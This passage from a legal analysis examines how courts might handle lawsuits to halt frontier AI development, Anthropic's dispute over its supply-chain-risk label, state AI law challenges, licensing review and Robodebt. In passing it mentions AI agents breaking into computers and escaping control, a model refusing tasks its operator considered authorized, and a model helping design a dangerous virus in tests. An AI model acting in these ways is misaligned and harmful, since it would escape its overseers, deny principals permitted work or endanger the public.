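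### Harm that may never happen

The nonprofits' lost staff hours may be enough to let them sue, but no court would halt an industry to prevent that loss. To get the order they want, the nonprofits have to show that the companies threaten much worse harm.

Plaintiffs have a good answer to the objection that the dispute is not ripe. The companies are training and selling models now, so a judge would not have to guess what they might do. But the catastrophe itself is uncertain, and federal judges are strict about that kind of uncertainty. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court rejected a suit by lawyers and journalists who feared that the government would intercept their calls, because the feared harm depended on a chain of guesses. The chain from today's models to human extinction would be longer.

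Nuisance law is more flexible. In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), a company was burying toxic waste above an abandoned coal mine in Illinois. It had a state permit, and the waste had not injured anyone. But experts testified that the ground would sink and that chemicals could then leak or explode. The Illinois Supreme Court ordered the company to close the site and dig up the waste, and said that a court does not have to wait for the harm to happen. Justice Howard Ryan wrote in a separate opinion that the more severe the harm, the lower the probability a court should require before it acts.

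The AI plaintiffs need Ryan's principle, but his colleagues did not adopt it, and they thought the Wilsonville harm highly probable. The experts in that case could also examine the soil and the mine beneath it. Nobody has a comparable way to measure the chance that a future model will escape control.

The recent hacks help the plaintiffs because they have already happened, but they better support a narrower order than the one the plaintiffs want. A judge convinced that agents keep breaking into computers could forbid the companies to test agents on machines connected to the internet. To justify a halt to all new models, the plaintiffs would have to persuade the judge that small escapes will lead to large ones and that no lesser precaution would prevent this.

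### Whether an order would prevent the harm

The companies could also argue that the plaintiffs have sued the wrong defendants, or too few of them. A California judge cannot realistically stop a laboratory in China, and an order against five companies would leave others free to build the same models, so the danger might arrive despite the order.

In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the federal government similarly argued that limiting emissions from new American cars would do little about climate change while emissions elsewhere grew. The Supreme Court answered that slowing or reducing a problem is enough for standing, even if the lawsuit would not solve it entirely. The plaintiffs in San Francisco can argue that delay also has value, since safety researchers could use the time.

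But the argument applies again when a judge weighs the benefits of the order. The judge should count only the risk that the order removes. If ordering a halt would lower the chance of a catastrophe over three years from 3% to 2%, the benefit is one percentage point.

### Judges and economic policy

California courts sometimes decline to hear claims under the state's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) that would require them to decide complicated economic policy. In *Desert Healthcare District v. PacifiCare* (2001), a health insurer had passed its financial risk to a group of doctors, which then went bankrupt and left a hospital unpaid. An appeals court refused to decide whether such arrangements were unfair, because doing so would have meant working out how the state should finance healthcare. A decision on how fast five companies may develop AI would have much wider effects.

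The plaintiffs can reply that legislators have not acted. When several states sued power companies over carbon emissions, the Supreme Court rejected their federal nuisance claims in *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (2011) because Congress had already given the Environmental Protection Agency authority over those emissions. Congress has not given any agency similar authority over frontier models. Swenson notes that this could change, since Democrats regained control of Congress in November 2026 and have stressed the need to regulate AI. A cautious judge might see that as a reason to wait.

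A plaintiff cannot use California's Unfair Competition Law to attack conduct that another statute permits. The companies could argue in their defence that SB 53, the state's AI safety statute, permits them to keep developing models because it requires safety plans. But the California Supreme Court held in *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999) that a legislature doesn't permit something merely by failing to forbid it, so SB 53 is probably not a complete defence.

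Other plaintiffs have sued developers over an alleged agreement to slow down. AI users in Florida and California have accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google of breaking competition law by publicly agreeing to "pace the frontier", according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. The case dates from September 2026 (ABC News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Companies that want to slow down might therefore have a reason to prefer a court order, since obeying a judge is much easier to defend than making a deal with competitors.

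### Free speech

An order to stop development would also invite a First Amendment defence. American courts have treated computer code as speech for some purposes, and they are especially hostile to orders that block speech before it is published. A company that plans to release its model's weights for anyone to download could argue that an injunction against the release is such an order.

The free-speech defence is weaker against a ban on training, because training consists mostly of running calculations on private computers. A judge might treat such a ban as a limit on conduct that happens to affect speech. The ban could then survive if it served an important interest and restricted little more speech than necessary. A ban on every new model, including harmless ones, would have trouble meeting the last condition.

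Judges have occasionally restrained speech for fear of a catastrophe. In *United States v. The Progressive* (1979), the government asked a federal judge to stop a magazine from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. Judge Robert Warren was reluctant, but he granted a preliminary injunction because he thought a mistaken ruling for the magazine could contribute to nuclear annihilation, which would also end the right to publish. The government dropped the case six months later, after similar information had appeared elsewhere. Warren had a stronger legal basis than a judge in San Francisco would, because the Atomic Energy Act banned the disclosure of such information and authorized injunctions to prevent it.

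### Weighing the harms before trial

A trial could be years away, so plaintiffs who fear an imminent catastrophe need a preliminary injunction. Florida has asked for one. Its attorney general sued OpenAI and Altman in a state court in Highlands County on 1 June 2026 (Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026)) and asked that court for a temporary injunction on 28 September (WLRN's *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development* (2026)). The injunction would bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. The motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Claims Journal.

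By the time Florida filed the motion, OpenAI had announced that it was pausing training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards. OpenAI can therefore argue that an emergency order is unnecessary. Florida can answer that the threat remains because OpenAI can resume training whenever it likes. Judges are also generally sceptical of defendants who stop only after being sued.

Judge Richard Posner reduced the decision on a preliminary injunction to a formula in *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* (1986), a dispute over the distribution of surgical staplers. A judge who has not yet heard all the evidence can make two mistakes. She can refuse an order to a plaintiff who deserves to win, or grant one against a defendant who does. Posner's rule is to choose the smaller expected mistake. The judge should grant the injunction if

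P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd

where P is the plaintiff's chance of winning at trial, Hp is the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the judge refuses, and Hd is the irreparable harm to the defendant if the judge grants it.

Suppose Ruth has a 40% chance of beating her insurer in court. Without more nursing, she faces $100,000 of harm that she could never recover. The extra nursing would cost the insurer $30,000. If the court refuses to order the nursing before the case is decided, the expected cost is 0.4 × $100,000, or $40,000. If it grants the order, the expected cost is 0.6 × $30,000, or $18,000. The court should therefore grant the order, even though Ruth will probably lose the case.

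Now suppose the four nonprofits have a 10% chance of winning and a pause until trial would cost the companies $200 billion. The expected cost of granting the order is 0.9 × $200 billion, or $180 billion. The expected harm of refusing, multiplied by 0.1, must exceed that, so it must be more than $1.8 trillion. If a catastrophe would do $100 trillion of damage, a little less than the world's annual economic output, its probability during the case must exceed 1.8%.

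These figures are illustrative, and the answer depends heavily on the chance of winning:

| Plaintiffs' chance of winning | Expected harm needed to justify the pause | Probability of a $100 trillion catastrophe needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $19.8 trillion | 19.8% |
| 10% | $1.8 trillion | 1.8% |
| 30% | $467 billion | 0.47% |
| 50% | $200 billion | 0.2% |

The plaintiffs could try to take the probability from Amodei's estimate. If his 25% referred to a $100 trillion catastrophe and the risk were spread evenly over twenty years, the chance of catastrophe during a three-year case would be about 4%. That is enough for an injunction if the plaintiffs have a 10% chance of winning. But if the order removed only a third of the risk, because developers elsewhere continued their work, it would prevent only about a 1.4% chance of catastrophe, and the judge should refuse it.

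### Why judges rarely calculate

Judges seldom put numbers into Posner's formula, and he did not expect them to. He offered it as a summary of what they already did. Judge Luther Swygert, who dissented in the stapler case, thought that even as a summary, the formula replaced a flexible inquiry with false precision.

In an AI case, every number would be a guess. Nobody can calculate a probability from past AI catastrophes, because there is no record of any, and the twenty years in the example could as easily be five or fifty. A small change in the assumptions reverses the answer. A judge would have to justify the chosen figure to an appeals court, which could reasonably choose another.

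Very large stakes also pose a problem. Some people would value the harm of human extinction at far more than $100 trillion, or say that no sum is high enough. A tiny chance of winning would then justify almost any order, and anyone could halt almost anything by describing a bad enough disaster. Courts avoid this by requiring a minimum chance of success, whatever the stakes. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), a case about Navy sonar and whales, the Supreme Court held that a plaintiff must show that she is likely to succeed and that irreparable harm is likely, not merely possible. A plaintiff with a 10% chance of success would fail that test. California's state courts let a severe harm make up for a weaker case, but they still require some possibility of success.

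Posner's formula also compares the plaintiffs' harm with the defendant's. The nonprofits' own loss is mostly staff time, while the catastrophe would fall on everybody. A judge can count harm to everyone else as part of the public interest, but would then also have to count the patients who might benefit from a medicine that a better model helped discover.

Money is a more practical obstacle. A California judge who grants a preliminary injunction must normally require the plaintiff to guarantee payment of the defendant's losses if the order turns out to be wrong. Four nonprofits could not guarantee $200 billion, or even a small fraction of it. Unless they qualified for an exemption for people who cannot pay, they would need the judge to set a much lower sum. They could win a permanent injunction after a trial without any guarantee, but the harm might already have happened by then.

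State governments have an advantage here. Florida's rules allow a judge to excuse the state from providing such a guarantee, and the attorney general does not need to show that his office diverted any resources. Florida's motion may therefore have a more realistic chance of producing an early order than the San Francisco case, although it concerns only one company.

### Engineered bacteria

Opponents of genetic engineering once got a court to stop an experiment before it had done any harm. In the early 1980s, scientists at the University of California wanted to spray bacteria on a field of potatoes. Ordinary *Pseudomonas syringae* bacteria help frost form on leaves. The scientists had deleted the gene responsible and hoped the altered bacteria would crowd out the natural ones and protect the crop. It would have been the first approved release of genetically engineered bacteria into the open.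 Critics feared the altered bacteria might spread, and some suggested they could affect rainfall.

The university needed approval from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) because it received federal research money, and the NIH approved the experiment in 1983. The activist Jeremy Rifkin's group, the Foundation on Economic Trends, sued with others. They relied on the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to examine the environmental effects of major actions before taking them. Judge John Sirica halted the experiment in May 1984.

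The appeals court upheld that order in *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985). It found that NIH had approved the release without properly assessing what would happen if the bacteria spread, and that the release could not go ahead until NIH had done so. The court did not find that the bacteria were dangerous. It struck out the part of Sirica's order that barred NIH from approving any other releases.

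The plaintiffs therefore had to show only that an agency had skipped a step required by statute, not that a disaster was likely or how much damage it would do. A judge with no training in microbiology could check that from the file. The order was also easy to justify because it lasted only until NIH had completed the step. After further reviews, the scientists sprayed their potatoes with the bacteria in 1987, with no known harm.

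Even a plaintiff who could sue under the same statute would find this harder today. In *Monsanto v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010), a case about genetically engineered alfalfa, the Supreme Court held that a NEPA violation does not automatically justify an injunction. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), it told judges to defer substantially to agencies on how thorough their environmental reviews should be.

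### The Large Hadron Collider

*Sancho v. Department of Energy* also relied on NEPA, but the suit failed. In March 2008, Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner asked a federal court in Hawaii to delay the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. They feared its collisions might create a tiny black hole that would swallow the Earth, or a kind of matter that would convert everything it touched. CERN, the European organization that built the collider, had published safety reviews that found no danger.

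Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the case that September, about two weeks after the first protons had travelled around the machine. The United States had paid less than a tenth of the cost and did not control the project, so she held that its contribution was not a "major federal action" under NEPA. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010 for a different reason, holding that Wagner had no standing because his fear of future harm was only speculative. The judges added that the US government's failure to write an environmental report would not cause the destruction of the Earth, and that an order against it would not stop CERN.

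The law professor Eric Johnson used the dispute to ask how a court should handle such a claim if it had to decide one. In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), he argued that the usual methods fail. A judge cannot check the physics, and almost every expert who can has a career tied to particle physics, often to the collider itself. Multiplying an unlimited harm by a tiny probability gives an answer that depends entirely on whether the probability is really zero.

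Johnson suggested that judges examine the reliability of the people who had judged the collider safe. He did not conclude that it was dangerous. A judge can ask whether the underlying theory is well established, whether the scientists might have made mistakes, whether the organization took criticism seriously, and who stood to gain. Johnson noted that the reasons for confidence had changed. Physicists first thought that such machines could not create black holes. When newer theories suggested that the collider might, physicists said that the black holes would evaporate. After critics questioned whether evaporation was certain, physicists pointed out that cosmic rays cause similar collisions in dense stars, which survive.

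*Probing the Improbable* (2010), by Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, shows why the chance that an argument is flawed can matter more than the risk it estimates. Suppose a safety report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that its reasoning is flawed. If the risk would be one in 1,000 with flawed reasoning, the overall risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's estimate.

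Johnson's questions fit frontier AI better than they fit the collider. Many of the leading experts work for the developers or hold shares in them, and a judge can find out which evaluations a company ran and whether it listened to staff who objected. The San Francisco plaintiffs are also in a better position than Sancho and Wagner were. They have sued the companies that run the experiments rather than a government that paid for part of one. Several of the companies' leaders have also said that their technology might be unsafe, while CERN's scientists insisted that the collider was safe.

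### A duty to assess first

Unlike Rifkin's group, the San Francisco plaintiffs have no statute that requires someone to assess the danger beforehand. NEPA applies to federal agencies, and a company training a model with its own money does not need an agency's approval. Without such a statute, the judge has to decide whether the models are too dangerous to build, a question the judges in *Heckler* avoided.

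SB 53 comes closer than any other California statute. The largest developers must publish a summary of their assessment of a new frontier model's catastrophic risks before releasing it. If a developer released a model without one, a judge could see the breach as easily as the judges in *Heckler* saw NIH's. But developers assess themselves, the duty to publish applies before release rather than before training, and the statute leaves penalties to the state's attorney general. It is unclear whether private groups could enforce the statute through the UCL.

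A legislature could go further and require an independent assessment before each large training run, with a right to sue if a company skipped it. A judge could then halt the run until the company complied, without having to estimate the harm from a world-ending catastrophe. As in *Heckler*, the halt might last only until the paperwork was done, unless the legislature also set a standard for how safe a model must be.

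## Court review of government decisions about AI

A frontier developer could also ask a judge to strike down such a law or overturn a decision officials made under it. Judicial review can therefore block oversight as well as provide it. In 2026 Anthropic sued the US defense department, and xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued two states.

### Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk

The defense department, which now calls itself the Department of War, has used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms barred it from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the department asked in late 2025 for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses," but Anthropic would not drop these two limits. On 24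 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it did not, he would label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February.

The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that companies that did business with the military could not do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. On 3 March he signed a formal designation that shut Anthropic out of contracts for national security systems.

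Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and challenges to actions under each go to a different court. Anthropic therefore filed two suits on 9 March, one in a federal trial court in California and one in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked all three measures with a preliminary injunction on 26 March, but did not require the department to keep using Claude. The government appealed, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled.

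On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim without a trial. The first claim was about free speech. The government may not punish a company for criticizing it, and in its memo, the department complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press." The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin was not persuaded, because the department had given Anthropic a top secret clearance during the two years the limits had been in place, and nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public.

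Anthropic also won on due process. A company has a protected liberty interest if the government damages its reputation and also takes away a legal right, such as the right to compete for government contracts. Lin applied the *Mathews* factors and found a serious risk of error. According to the memo, Anthropic might switch off or alter Claude during a military operation. But Anthropic cannot reach a model once the department has installed it, as the company could have explained if anyone had asked. By the time of the ruling, the government had dropped that claim and argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. Lin replied that the department tests each version and decides whether to install it.

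Her third ground was that Hegseth had exceeded his authority. The statute concerns the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" a system, which Lin took to mean covert acts rather than open disagreement over a contract. It also required Hegseth to tell Congress which less intrusive measures he had considered, and his letters did not mention any. Under the department's regulations, the risk assessment should have come from its under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Emil Michael, the official who was negotiating with Anthropic.

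Finally, Lin found the designation arbitrary, meaning the government had not given a reasoned explanation for it. Michael had written his four-page memo after Trump and Hegseth announced the outcome. The day after the designation, he emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Anthropic lost, however, on its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.

The D.C. Circuit reached a different result under the other statute, a 2018 law on supply chain security. In April it refused to suspend the designation while the case went on. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C.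 Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the department's view that Claude posed a risk the statute covered. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks that the department considered authorized and necessary. Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work. The decision did not overturn Lin's ruling against the wider bans.

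On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the D.C. Circuit's judges to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), it argued that the majority had given the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. The case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

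Although the statutes differ, the judges also disagreed about how much evidence the government needs. Lin required a specific reason to suspect Anthropic, since the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The D.C. Circuit's majority accepted a reasonable fear as enough. A safety regulator that suspected a model of concealing dangerous behaviour would fare better under the majority's approach, but it could still satisfy Lin if it had test results, showed them to the developer and considered the reply.

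### xAI's challenges to state laws

A 2024 Colorado law required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" in important decisions such as hiring and lending. xAI challenged the law as a violation of free speech. Such a claim treats a model's answers, or the developer's choices about them, as speech that the state may not dictate. Colorado had a reasonable counterargument, because governments may forbid discrimination even when it takes the form of words. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court gave the example of an employer who has to take down a sign reading "White Applicants Only."

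On 27 April 2026, a federal court paused enforcement of the state law that xAI had challenged, without deciding who was right. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that the state had repealed the law by July. A repeal normally ends a challenge to the old law, so xAI escaped its duties under the law without winning its case. The lawsuit may not have caused the repeal, since legislators had already postponed the law in 2025.

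xAI did worse in Minnesota, which banned AI tools that generate realistic nude images of people from clothed ones. The penalty is $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on 27 July 2026, five days before the ban took effect, and argued that it restricted speech too broadly. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the court refused to block the ban, mainly because xAI had waited about three months after the law passed and had not shown irreparable harm. xAI appealed in September. Neither case has settled whether a state violates free speech when it regulates what a model produces.

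### Whether a licence requirement would violate free speech

A law requiring developers to get a licence before releasing a model would raise the same question more sharply, because it would apply before publication. In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, wanted to publish an encryption program, but the government treated it as a weapon that needed an export licence. A trial judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech, and an appeals panel agreed in 1999. The appeals court then withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing took place.

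Mark and Scher (2025) point out in *Governing AI R&D* that *Bernstein* is not binding. They think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms researchers write, but not a model's weights. This distinction makes sense because a person can read an algorithm and learn from it, while only a computer can use the weights. Mark and Scher also expect courts to protect text that people write with a model as those people's speech. The judge in Garcia's case against Character.AI was not ready to treat a chatbot's output as speech.

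AI licensing could be lawful even if model weights counted as speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a state may require films to be submitted to censors in advance only if the censors decide quickly, go to court themselves to ban a film, and the court rules promptly. Mark and Scher think that AI licensing would probably be lawful under similar conditions. They are less confident about a law that classified AI research as secret, since the government would have to prove a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. The *Freedman* conditions would still be awkward for an AI regulator, because thorough testing takes time and the regulator would have to prove its case to a judge.

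### How a court would review a refused licence

Suppose Congress creates an agency to license frontier models and tells it to refuse any model whose release would pose an "unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm." A developer called Larch applies. The agency's testers try 500 times to get the model to help design a dangerous virus and succeed 15 times, a rate of 3%. The agency's limit is 1%, so it refuses the license. It also forbids Larch to use the model inside the company, and Larch sues.

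Larch has standing because it has lost the chance to sell its model, and the dispute is ripe because the refusal is final. The judges would normally work from the agency's file.

They would then ask whether the statute gave the agency the power it used. Until 2024, a court had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, a rule called *Chevron* deference. The Supreme Court ended that rule in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. Larch's judges would decide whether using a model internally counts as "release," and the agency would probably lose on that point. Congress can still expressly leave decisions to an agency, and the phrase "unreasonable risk" leaves the agency some judgment. An agency without such a statute would be in a much weaker position, because *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) requires clear authorization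 from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic and political importance. Mark and Scher conclude that AI licensing would need new legislation.

If the agency had adopted its 1% limit without the required public notice, a court could block the limit, as happened with Arkansas's care formula. Larch could also complain that it never saw the test results, but its constitutional claim to see them might be weak. A first-time applicant may have no property interest in a licence, much as the teacher in *Roth* had none in a second year's work. Mark and Scher therefore advise legislators to specify what a developer is entitled to and when the entitlement begins. A company that already holds a licence is better protected. Federal law usually requires an agency to warn it and let it fix the problem before revoking the licence, unless it broke the rules wilfully or public safety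 requires faster action.

The judges would also examine the agency's reasons. Suppose Larch had told the agency that the version it planned to sell had a safety filter, which the testers had switched off. With the filter on, only two of the 500 attempts (0.4%) succeeded. If the agency ignored this, the judges would probably overturn the refusal, and the agency's lawyers could not defend it in court with a new reason. If the agency had explained that users often disable such filters, the judges would probably accept its decision even if they disagreed. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), a case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court told judges to be especially deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science.

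If Larch won, the judges would usually send the application back to the agency rather than grant the licence themselves, and the agency could refuse again with better reasons. Larch would have to keep the model off the market in the meantime. If the law instead let developers release models until a regulator ordered them to stop, a court could keep the model in use by suspending the order.

### Challenges under the EU AI Act

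If the European Commission fines a company under the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, or orders it to withdraw a model, the company can ask the EU's General Court in Luxembourg to annul the decision. It has two months to sue, and either side can appeal the court's ruling to the Court of Justice on points of law. Judges can cancel, reduce or increase a fine, but they usually overturn the Commission's technical assessments only for a clear error. Unless the court suspends an order, the company generally has to obey it while the case continues.

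National authorities enforce much of the rest of the Act, including most of the rules on high-risk systems such as hiring software. A company can challenge their decisions in national courts, which can ask the Court of Justice how to interpret the Act.

People who think the Commission has been too lenient have far fewer options. They can usually challenge a decision addressed to someone else in the EU courts only if it affects them directly and in a way that distinguishes them from everyone else. In *Carvalho* (2021), families from several countries argued that the EU's climate targets were too weak. The Court of Justice held that they could not sue, even though climate change might affect each of them differently. A group worried about an AI catastrophe would face the same objection. Anyone can complain to a national authority about a breach of the Act, but a complaint does not guarantee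 action.

Constantin (2026) writes in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that Anthropic's dispute could not have taken this form in Europe. The AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes, so a company excluded by a European defence ministry would have to rely on other laws, such as those on public contracts.

### Protection against arbitrary power, or a veto for companies

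The best argument for letting developers sue is that governments can misuse their power to restrict AI. In his two threats, Hegseth treated Anthropic as both essential to national security and a danger to it. Anthropic estimated that the bans would cost it billions of dollars in 2026. In Lin's case, 38 people working in AI told the court that such punishment would discourage experts from discussing how AI could be misused. A government with a licensing system could punish developers more quietly, by refusing licences to those that criticise it or will not remove their safety limits. Just Security's *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext* argues that judges should respect an agency's expertise without accepting a false reason for its decision.

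Others think judges have interfered too much. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a claim of national security cannot end judicial review, but objects that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses of its technology. The department could have avoided that uncertainty by choosing another supplier, which Lin said it was free to do.

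Another concern is that rich companies can wear regulators down. The European Commission fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion in 2009 for abusing its market power, and the case lasted until 2024, when the Court of Justice confirmed that the fine was void. A small regulator might weaken its rules to avoid such a fight. But companies do not have a veto, since xAI failed to block Minnesota's ban and an agency that loses in court can often decide again.

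A more serious problem is that courts can reliably review only one kind of mistake, the wrongful refusal of a license. Suppose an agency wrongly refuses to license five models and wrongly licenses five dangerous ones. The developers of the refused models can all sue, but perhaps nobody can sue over the dangerous models until one of them hurts someone. An agency that wants to avoid losing in court would have a reason to license more models, whatever the risk.

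### Clear duties and a right to sue

Legislators could partly correct this imbalance. Under current law, American courts rarely order an agency to act. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death row prisoners asked the Food and Drug Administration to stop states from using unapproved drugs for executions. The Supreme Court held that courts generally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), it held that a court can order an agency to act only if a statute requires a specific action.

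The wording of an AI statute would therefore matter a great deal. If the statute says an agency "may" test frontier models, a judge can do little when the agency tests none. But a judge can enforce a rule that the agency "must" test every model above a stated size before release and publish the results within 60 days, because it is clear whether the agency has complied. A specific duty also helps developers, who know what they have to do and can sue if the agency demands more. *Don't Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI* (Wilf-Townsend, 2026) similarly recommends bright lines for liability, clear safe harbours and enforcement by agencies, because private lawsuits can take years to establish basic rules.

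A duty also needs someone who can enforce it. Congress has let private citizens sue over breaches of many environmental statutes, but in federal court they have to show an injury of their own. Congress could instead set a fine and let private people sue for it on the government's behalf in return for a share. The Supreme Court held in *Vermont Agency of Natural Resources v. Stevens* (2000) that people who bring such suits over fraud against the government have standing, though some judges doubt that the arrangement is constitutional. State legislatures have more freedom to decide who may sue.

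### Voluntary commitments

Court review of government decisions doesn't help if a developer has only promised the government that it will test its models. If the developer skips a test, it has broken no statute, and no official has made a decision that a judge could review. A state might still sue under consumer protection law, but the court would only decide whether the promise misled people.

Courts can still review an informal arrangement if officials use threats to obtain it. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a New York official may not coerce insurers into dropping a gun-rights group because of its views. Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic was only a social media post, and the government later conceded that he had no statutory authority for it. Lin reviewed it anyway because it took effect immediately and contractors who ignored it could lose military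 work. But a company has to be willing to sue, and one that depends on the government's goodwill may prefer to accept the arrangement.

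## Remedies and whether they changed conduct

A court order binds a company in a way that a voluntary promise does not, but its effect depends partly on which remedy the plaintiff gets.

| Remedy | What the judge has to do | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | State what the law requires | The defendant fixes the legal fault and carries on, as South Wales Police did with facial recognition |
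| Injunction | Define the forbidden conduct and punish disobedience | The defendant adopts another faulty system, as Arkansas did |
| Refunds and damages | Work out who lost what | The defendant pays and changes nothing |
| Consent decree with a monitor | Approve the terms and supervise them, often for years | The defendant complies on paper, or never finishes the job |
| Deletion of data or models | Identify what the defendant built from unlawful data | Nobody can confirm that every copy has gone |

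A large fine does not guarantee that a company will comply with a settlement. Facebook settled a privacy case in 2012 with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for breaking that settlement and accepted stricter terms. In 2023 the FTC accused it of breaking those terms too.

### Robodebt

Australian welfare benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. From July 2015, the government looked for overpayments by taking a person's income from tax records, spreading it evenly over the period it covered, and comparing the result with what the person had reported. Suppose Mia was unemployed for half a year and truthfully reported no income, then earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the other half. Her A$26,000 averaged A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appeared to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits. Unless she could explain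 the difference, often by finding payslips from years earlier, she would owe the government money.

According to Justice Beach (2026) in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people in this way and collected about A$751 million. Its own lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law, and a tribunal that heard individual appeals repeatedly rejected the method.

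Public criticism in late 2016 led the government to pause, but not end, the scheme in January 2017. That April the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded that it was lawful. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation.

Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019. According to InDaily's *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt* (2022), government lawyers advised in March that she had a "very good" chance of winning, and the government dropped the debt, which avoided a ruling on averaging. A defendant can often avoid a ruling in a test case by giving the plaintiff what she wants.

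Victoria Legal Aid brought another case that June for Deanna Amato. The government had sent eight letters to her old address, decided that she owed A$2,754, and taken her whole tax refund of A$1,709.87. In September the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that aspects of averaging did not comply with the law. According to The Conversation, an internal email on 19 November told staff to stop raising debts on averaging alone. Eight days later the government agreed to court orders stating that Amato's debt was invalid. Victoria Legal Aid's *‘I hope everyone gets the opportunity for justice’* (2019) reports that she had already got her refund back and that the government agreed to pay her A$92 in interest.

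The lawsuits probably ended Robodebt, although no judge ruled against the scheme while it was running. Three years of criticism had produced only a pause, and the government could ignore the tribunal because each decision settled only one person's debt. A Federal Court judgment would have been much harder to ignore. The press may have affected the timing. According to the Australian Times, the government gave in after newspapers reported on its legal advice.

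The government later refunded what it had collected through averaging and cancelled the remaining debts. A class action filed on the day of the internal email also sought compensation, and in 2021 a judge approved a settlement of about A$112 million. A new government then set up a royal commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence. The commission published thousands of documents, many of which the plaintiffs' lawyers had never seen. The documents supported a new claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had recklessly ignored the possibility. Two members of the class tried to reopen the settlement, and the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation. Beach approved the new settlement in June 2026.

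The political process therefore did more than litigation to establish who had known what, and the evidence it produced greatly increased the compensation. But only about 125,000 people registered for the new compensation, according to The New Daily (2026). People who had repaid unlawful debts can choose a fixed A$1,750 or an individual assessment. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says the individually assessed payments should start in mid-2028.

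The government had expected the wider package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, but the scheme cost taxpayers more than A$2.4 billion. The anti-corruption commission found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, but it did not refer them for prosecution because much of the evidence was inadmissible in a criminal trial. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government publish the rules behind its automated decisions and consider creating a body to audit them.

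### Michigan's fraud software

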